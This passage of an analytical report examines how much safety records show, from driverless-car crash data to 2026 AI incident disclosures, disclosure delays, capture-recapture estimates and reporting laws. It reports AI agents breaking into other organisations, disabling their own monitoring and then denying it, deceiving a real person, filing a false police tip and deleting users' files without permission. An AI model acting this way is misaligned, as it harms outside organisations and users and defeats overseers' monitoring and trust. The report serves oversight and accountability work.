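Empty cars also improve the injury figures, because a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 14% of the more serious driverless crashes when the car was empty and in 44% when it was occupied, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. If Waymo's crashes followed the same pattern and its cars were never empty, its reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags go off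 whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the result.

Jang also tried to learn about operators that publish no mileage by comparing how often driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind with how often they were hit. Human drivers as a group strike another car from behind as often as another car strikes them. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The ratio was similar without Waymo's crashes, though the interval was wide. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this kind of method suits driverless cars, because the software may also change how often other drivers run into them. For example, a car that brakes abruptly would be struck more often and so look better on this measure.

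### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 993,000 miles for Tesla drivers not using it, and one per 702,000 miles for American drivers overall. It counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, and attributes them to Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. A person supervises the car while Autopilot is on, so the Autopilot figure measures the driver and the software together.

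The comparison is misleading mainly because people tend to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose a car crashes once in 2 million highway miles and once in 500,000 city miles, whether Autopilot is on or off. If 90% of the miles with Autopilot and 30% of the miles without it are on highways, Autopilot will appear to prevent 58% of crashes even though it makes no difference. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages and found that the apparent benefit disappeared. The American average also includes many old cars that lack automatic braking.

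Tesla may not know about all of its cars' crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla learns of most crashes from messages its cars send automatically when an airbag goes off. Airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

Unlike Tesla's averages, the federal files list individual crashes, with dates and injuries. But they contain no mileage, and in the files published up to 2025, Tesla had its crash descriptions blacked out as confidential. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An outsider can use these files to investigate particular crashes, but not to calculate whether a Tesla is safer with Autopilot on.

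### What Cruise left out

In April 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. A million miles provides little evidence about severe crashes, because even an average human driver has a 68% chance of covering that distance without a serious-injury crash, according to Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, where Cruise did most of its driving.

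On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. Internet problems interrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day described the collision but left out the dragging, as did an update about ten days later.

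California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise's fines were small. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with the Justice Department in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits was far more costly. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

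### What compulsory reports and known mileage add

Cruise reported the crash but omitted the worst part, the dragging. A count of injury crashes in the federal files would still have included this one. Because Cruise had a legal duty to report, the omission was an offence, and investigators could compare the written report with the video.

An assessor who knows an operator's mileage can work out how much the operator would have to hide. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo published only three, so it would have had to leave out about 55, each of which probably involved the police, a hospital and an insurer. Otherwise, it would have had to exaggerate its mileage by a factor of about 19. Neither is plausible, so an assessor needs little trust in Waymo to accept that its cars have far fewer serious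 crashes than human drivers.

The same check does not work for deaths. At the national rate, we would expect only about three, so leaving out one or two would greatly change the record. Waymo would find it hard to conceal a death on a public street, but the agent service's operator could leave out a deletion and there would be no police report to reveal it. Nobody has measured how often human clerks wipe a hospital's records by mistake, so an assessor could not work out how many deletions to expect in 10 million tasks.

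## What have AI developers' own incident histories shown?

AI developers rely mainly on tests when they argue that a new model is safe to release. Their experience with earlier models plays a smaller part, and mostly helps them find out what can go wrong. In 2026, many incidents came to light months after they happened, which made it possible to check how complete the developers' public histories were.

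### How developers use their own history

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks for managing risks from their most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares published research on such cases with long-standing practice in industries such as aviation. In most of this research, a developer argues that a model is safe because nobody can find anything wrong with it when it is due for release. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they base their argument on decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues found little discussion of evidence from the rest of a model's life, including its use after release.

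In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models without waiting for an incident, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The same report warns that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because models change too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data.

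Developers do describe deployment experience in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that outside evaluators compiled for a wider report on the risks of advanced AI, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's cards for three models. In each, an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The evaluators believe that most of the incidents they took from public documents happened during real use. Anthropic therefore describes failures from its own history in its cards, whereas the invented agent service cites its history to show that it had none.

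OpenAI also uses its history to look for problems. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it uses incident reports to help identify risks. It also searches conversations from its live services, and found that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of its published rules for model behaviour. Searching for worsening mood takes little effort and finds failures that annoy people, but it can miss failures that users haven't noticed yet, such as lost files.

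OpenAI has a monitor for agents that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, so its alerts can't be treated as a count of failures.

### Twelve cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next four months, the public learned of many other cases, several of which had happened before the attack. Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

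| Case | Event | Developer learned | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents post on a dormant German wiki | Spring | Before September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Gemini enters three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
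| OpenAI model uses an access key without permission | By 25 May | 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Agents try to enter a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | OpenAI link unconfirmed | 28 September | Transluce, a research lab |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | OpenAI |
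| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Unclear | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Meta model hacks a company | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Meta |
| OpenAI agents weaken their monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 6 October for the second | 20 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | A few weeks before disclosure | Unclear | 18 November | OpenAI |

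In the Hugging Face case, the public knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. It traced the attack to its agents the next day and announced this on 21 July.

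The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public two weeks later, 98 days after the event, and complained that OpenAI had been too slow. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

Most of the twelve cases happened while developers were training or testing models, or using them for internal work. An operator that reported only on its service to customers could truthfully leave those cases out. Other failures happened in ordinary use, where customers could discover them and report them publicly. By 12 July, several software developers had reported that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had deleted their files and databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing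 Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence about any particular deletion.

### What would a reader have concluded on 1 July?

By mid-June, the catalogue of agent incidents had 44 entries. The evaluators had found 18 in their own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies had shared two anonymously. In 25 of the incidents, an agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, its deception could have fooled a user who checked closely. But no agent had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so the evaluators thought routine monitoring could catch every case if companies used it.

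A reader on 1 July could reasonably have concluded that agents sometimes cheat and hide it, but that none had broken into another organisation. OpenAI later called the Hugging Face attack the first known autonomous AI cyberattack, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

By 1 July, Gemini had entered three companies, Claude models had breached at least one organisation, and an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal, making at least five organisations in total. A reader who applied the rule of three to six months without a reported break-in would have calculated an upper confidence bound of six a year, or an average of three in those six months. The true number was already higher, and the reader would have missed this by assuming that every break-in was public by then.

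Allowing for missing reports by assuming that each incident had a 60% chance of being reported would have raised the bound to ten a year, or five in six months, just enough to cover the known cases. The reader had reason to make some allowance because, according to the catalogue, companies might have failed to report, or even notice, much more severe incidents.

The five break-ins were probably not independent. The same company, Irregular, ran the tests in which Gemini and Meta's model hacked other companies. It said Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If one faulty set-up led to all the Claude and Gemini breaches, only two independent failures had occurred by 1 July, which does not contradict the original bound. The five organisations would still have been right to think that the public record understated their risk.

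OpenAI had warning signs before the attack that outsiders mostly could not see. During training in May and June, its agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the environments. These were precursors, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

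### Why the cases were missing

Some cases were missing because nobody had noticed them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-October OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical, so the logs contained evidence of a problem from the start. But another AI model, which graded the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour.

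Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a wiki for German software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI knew about the episode but did not classify it as something it needed to disclose. It had considered the episode similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already shared. It also said, plausibly, that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

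Google confirmed the three break-ins involving Gemini after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. We don't know when Google discovered them, so we can't tell whether it had known for some time without publishing them or had only recently found out.

OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new framework on 16 September. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, even if they cause no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve another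 organisation, so the most harmful incidents are likely to be the slowest to appear.

### Has disclosure become faster?

According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI's first six reports included cases it had discovered on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which were 114, 69 and 38 days before it published them. By October, OpenAI was disclosing incidents much sooner. On 3 October, an agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October, 12 and 10 business days after those dates, which met the longer of its two targets.

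Part of this improvement may not be real, because the record on 26 November included an October incident only if the developer had disclosed it within eight weeks. Suppose a developer always publishes half of its incidents after two weeks and the other half after 100 days. In late November, a reader would see only the first half of October's incidents and conclude that disclosure now takes two weeks. The other half would not appear until January or February. The same bias affects counts by month. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page in mid-October had happened in May or June, but that does not mean the autumn was safer.

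Developers may have many more incidents still to disclose. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The 19 on OpenAI's page would be roughly one in a thousand of these, but the larger figure covers more than one company and may include harmless alerts and repeated examples of the same behaviour. One of OpenAI's published reports alone covers 27 separate summaries in which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. OpenAI warned that its first six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs, or the full range and severity of known cases, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

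### Do the disclosures count in the developers' favour?

Developers revealed seven of the twelve cases in the table without any known outside prompting. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, and it contacted the organisations involved. OpenAI published the case of the email scripts even though the agent never ran them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

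In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the writer thezvi considered OpenAI's models fundamentally misaligned but praised the company for pausing their internal use to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail.

Customers who only counted published incidents would penalise this openness. A company that reviewed 141,000 runs and reported three breaches has given better evidence than one that says it knows of none but has not checked.

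The evidence on break-ins is also strong, but less favourable to developers. In six of the twelve cases, an agent broke into another organisation's systems or tried to. Anthropic and Meta each revealed one of these cases unprompted. The other four came out through a victim, a government, a research lab and a newspaper's inquiry. According to Global News, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software distribution service, only after others had reported it publicly. These numbers do not prove that developers hid the worst cases, because outsiders may be more likely to discover break-ins than misconduct inside a company. But without outsiders, we would probably know much less about break-ins.

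Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and Meta followed six days later. The attack gave every developer a reason to search old records and made it riskier to stay silent. An assessor therefore shouldn't use the reporting rate after July to judge how complete the record was before then, or assume that a developer under less scrutiny would report as much.

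### An outside test in late July

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two, according to Hindustan Times. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported the results on 5 August. On 23 October, Anthropic published more detail on one episode from the institute's testing.

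The institute was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. In the episode Anthropic described, the task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve some data. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person outside the simulation when its first attempts failed. It was hard to stop even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to behave this way.

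About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent and similar, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.5% to 14%. The number of affected runs is a better basis for this estimate than the 19 actions, because an agent that takes one unsanctioned action may take several in the same run. Comparing the two models would require knowing how many runs each had.

None of this gives a failure rate for ordinary use. The 8% figure would imply about 820,000 tasks with unsanctioned actions among the agent service's 10 million, but it doesn't carry over, because customers ask the agent to do things like process invoices, not break into networks. Prompts and safeguards also affect the rate. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. Dividing 820,000 by 100 still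 wouldn't give a valid forecast, because that reduction came from different models and a different measure of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's review of its own tests found three breaches in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, compared with about one in 12 in the institute's test. The institute counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic was describing breaches of real organisations. In Anthropic's cases, someone had also connected the models to the internet by mistake, and only runs with a connection could have led to such a breach. If only 1,000 of the 141,000 runs had a connection, the rate would be 3 in 1,000.

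The institute's test is still valuable because it used a known number of runs and outsiders judged the results. If the true rate under those conditions was 8%, the chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in 122 runs was about 1 in 34,000. A small outside test can quickly reveal a common problem, even though it can't measure how often customers encounter it.

### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from many developers, so no single company decides which failures are included. But the collections still include only failures that somebody disclosed.

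In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed collection of incidents involving AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took some action itself, and in 81 of the 336 (24%) someone suffered actual harm.

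These figures cover all 487 records. The records reached the registry in four ways, and the way a record arrived largely determines whether it involves harm, so the figures don't show that a quarter of agent failures cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
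| Weakness that someone reported to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 336 harmless demonstrations of agents misbehaving, the share of records involving harm would fall from 24% to 12%, although agents would be no safer. Removing the records from a single research website raises the share from 24% to 31%.

Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Harm occurred in 8% of records involving agents that need a person's approval for important actions, and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. Human approval may well prevent harm, but an operator can't cite this gap as proof, because only two of the records for approval-based agents came from attacks in real use or failures without an attacker. Both involved harm. The rest were mostly weaknesses and demonstrations that had never hurt anyone.

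Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot provide failure rates. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. A single record may cover one victim or a large attack with thousands. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

Other counts differ mainly because they include different kinds of incident. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping human control, counted 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 339 in total, almost as many as the AI Index counted in all of 2025.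 The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697 by September 2026, but that entry concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a number-plate tracking system to follow a woman, which has little bearing on whether an AI agent will delete a hospital's files.

Williams and Scurrell believe these figures greatly underestimate the harm, because companies have commercial reasons not to report and the law requires reports only of serious cases. They also take the rising counts as a sign that safety work is falling further behind, but the counts alone don't show this. If the use of AI tripled between 2024 and 2025 while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. More reporting could also raise the count without any change in how often AI systems fail.

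Databases are much better at showing how failures happen. Kumar and colleagues compared the records in their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, and InjecAgent covers none of them. An agent might, for example, run a destructive command while trying to do its job. The agent service could pass all 1,054 tests, and its operator would still have learned nothing about the risk of an accidental deletion.

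Researchers at Texas A&M University reconstructed reported incidents in isolated computer environments. They built 108 tests and reproduced the original harm in 96, according to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金*. Some failures recurred only with older or weaker models, or after changes to the set-up. In 62 cases there was no attacker, and the agent overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test system that shared a database with the live one. The most common causes of harm were acting on the wrong target and having permission to take drastic actions without confirmation or a limit. Repeating a rule such as "do not change anything" in the instructions did not prevent most of the harm. An operator that has not yet had a severe failure could use these findings to check whether its agent can access live records during tests or delete them without approval.

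## What makes an operator's record stronger evidence?

An operator's record is stronger evidence if the operator decides what to count, and how, before the reporting period begins. But someone else has to look for failures independently to find out how many the record misses.

### Deciding in advance what counts

An operator's record is stronger evidence if the operator defines a severe failure before any failures occur. Suppose the operator of an agent service announces in January that a severe failure is any injury, or any loss of data that the customer can't fully restore within a day. If the agent wipes a hospital's records in June and the hospital can't restore them within a day, staff can't call the failure minor on the grounds that it affected only one customer. The operator should also fix the record's start date and keep old failures in every later edition, so that it can't advertise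 only a period without failures.

It is hard to write a usable definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance about how companies should apply the EU's AI Act. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, companies assessing environmental harm under the draft should consider the environment's prior condition and how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is. Companies still have to use judgement, but an outsider can check their answers more easily than a claim that an incident was minor.

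The operator should publish its exposure in the same detail. If it reports how many tasks each model version ran and how many of those allowed the agent to delete something important, an assessor can use the 100,000 relevant tasks instead of all 10 million.

Outsiders also need the logs, but reading a random sample won't reveal rare failures. If an auditor read 3,000 of the agent service's tasks and found nothing wrong, they could use the rule of three to exclude only rates above 1 in 1,000, or 5,000 severe failures a year. Searching every log for signs of trouble, such as a customer restoring a backup soon after the agent finished, would be better.

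Hospital reviewers already do this by searching patients' records for "triggers", such as an antidote to an overdose, and then reading those cases closely. In a 2011 study in *Health Affairs*, David Classen and colleagues compared this method with others on 795 patients' records from three American hospitals. The trigger search found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. Many of the events did only temporary harm, so the gap may be smaller for severe ones.

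An operator could also prove that it had not edited its logs later. Each day, it would give an outsider a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint can't reveal a failure that the software never logged.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture can measure the reporting probability if someone else keeps a separate list of the same kind of event. Suppose the operator lists 20 unintended deletions and an independent monitor that collects customer complaints lists 15. Six appear on both lists.

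The monitor's 15 events serve as a sample of everything that happened. The operator caught six of them, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all the deletions, its 20 are 40% of the total, which must therefore be 50:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two lists contain 29 different events, so an estimated 21 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. The 95% confidence interval for the operator's 40% runs from about 16% to 68%, so the total could be from about 30 to 120 events.

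The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Usually this is wrong, because some failures are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose there were 100 deletions, of which 20 were easy to notice and 80 were not. The operator catches 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the rest, and the monitor catches 45% and 7.5%. On average, the operator will list 20 and the monitor 15, with six on both, as before. The formula again gives a total of 50, although there were 100 deletions and the operator caught only 20% of them.

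The two lists can also overlap too little, which makes the operator look worse than it is. This happens if customers complain to the monitor mainly when the operator ignores them. With three shared events instead of six, the estimated total would double to 100. Some vendors' monitors copy entries from the operator's own status page, which creates false overlap and makes the operator look better.

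An assessor can reduce the bias by estimating conspicuous and inconspicuous events separately. In the example, this would give the right total on average, but the lists would usually share at most one inconspicuous event, too few for a reliable estimate. A third list, perhaps from insurers, would help show whether the first two depend on each other.

None of this works directly for a kind of failure that appears on neither list. The agent service reports no severe failures, so an assessor would have to measure the reporting probability for lesser deletions and judge whether it applies to severe ones. Staff are more likely to notice a severe failure, but the company has more to lose by publishing it. If the 40% reporting probability applies, the service's upper bound rises from 1.5 to 3.75 severe failures a year. At 16%, the bottom of the interval, it rises to about nine.

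### Planting failures

A second method is to stage failures and count how many the operator detects. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, so the screeners caught about 4%. Nobody could have calculated this rate from the number of weapons screeners confiscated from real passengers.

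An auditor could open accounts with the agent service under false names, fill them with dummy files and have the agent delete the files. If 30 of 50 staged deletions appeared in the operator's incident log, the estimated chance of detection would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. This method needs no second list of incidents, and it can test how the operator handles a kind of failure that has never happened.

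An operator that caught 29 out of 29 staged failures would show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such failures. If it also published everything it caught, the upper bound for the agent service would be about 1.7 severe failures a year, close to the 1.5 that perfect reporting would give.

Staged failures can't easily test whether managers would publish a real one, because the auditor has to reveal the test before the company announces the fake failure. In the earlier five-stage example, staged failures would measure the share of failures that reached the company's internal system (43%), but not the share that reached the public (30%).

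Staff may also recognise the tests, for instance because the fake customers are all new, and handle the fake complaints more carefully than real ones. And an auditor can plant only failures that someone has thought of. Before 2026, few auditors would have tested whether OpenAI would notice its agents posting thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki.

### Protecting people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

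The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

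NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how often mistakes happen, because pilots choose whether to send them. The scheme's strength is in revealing hazards that airlines would otherwise not hear about. Removing the details that identify a flight encourages pilots to report, but it also hinders capture-recapture by making reports harder to match with an airline's own list.

Employees of AI companies have some legal protection too. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the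 report monthly updates. But these rules cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovered a wiped database would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### What AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for companies that train "frontier" models, which California and Illinois define as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026).

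The state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents". California and Illinois define four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage.
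- A developer loses control of a model, which causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's definition is close to these because Illinois closely followed both earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table's details come from the statutes, the European Commission's *Article 73* (the EU's rule on reporting), and IRMI, an insurance publisher that restates New York's rules clause by clause.

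| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law, involving a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authorities, which notify the Commission | Set by member states |
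| California SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

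The EU's rule will have little effect at first. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate part of the Act, Article 55, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Few of the failures this report covers would meet the American definitions. If the agent wiped a hospital's records and nobody was hurt, no state would require a report. If a patient was hurt, the company that trained the model would have to report it, and that company may not be the one running the service. Most of the twelve cases from 2026 injured nobody. The case most likely to qualify is the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor and then denied it, but a lawyer could dispute whether its actions materially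 increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The deadlines start when a company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had entered an Australian government portal in June, so even a 72-hour limit would not have required a report before August. If a developer never searches its logs, it may never learn of an incident, and the deadline for reporting it may never start.

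Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. The public will get only yearly totals without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the three laws requires developers to publish how much people use their models, so nobody could calculate failure rates from these totals. State officials will know more, and they can compare developers' reports with those from members of the public, who can also report incidents. But the definition of an incident is so narrow that there may be almost no reports from either source.

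The fines are small for the companies they apply to, which are only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller frontier developers also have to report. The version of New York's act that legislators passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. In the earlier example, a company would lose $2 million by disclosing a failure and $50 million if someone discovered that it had hidden one, so hiding cost less on average if the chance of discovery was below 4%. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold only to 3.9%, and a $10 million fine to 3.3%. An auditor who raised the chance of discovery from 2% to 10% would have a much larger effect, since hiding the failure would then cost $5.1 million on average with a $1 million fine.

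Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

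But the audit covers only the section of the Act that requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents. The duty to report them is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have promised more than these laws require. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor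 and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see failures that staff discussed but never published. An evaluator with the right to publish could have disclosed the posts OpenAI's agents made on the German wiki, even though OpenAI decided not to. An evaluator would add much less to the public record without that right, or if the company could end their access at any time.

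Four of the twelve cases from 2026 became public after the companies signed the accord, and Anthropic or OpenAI revealed each of them. An assessor still has only their word that the list is complete.

### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

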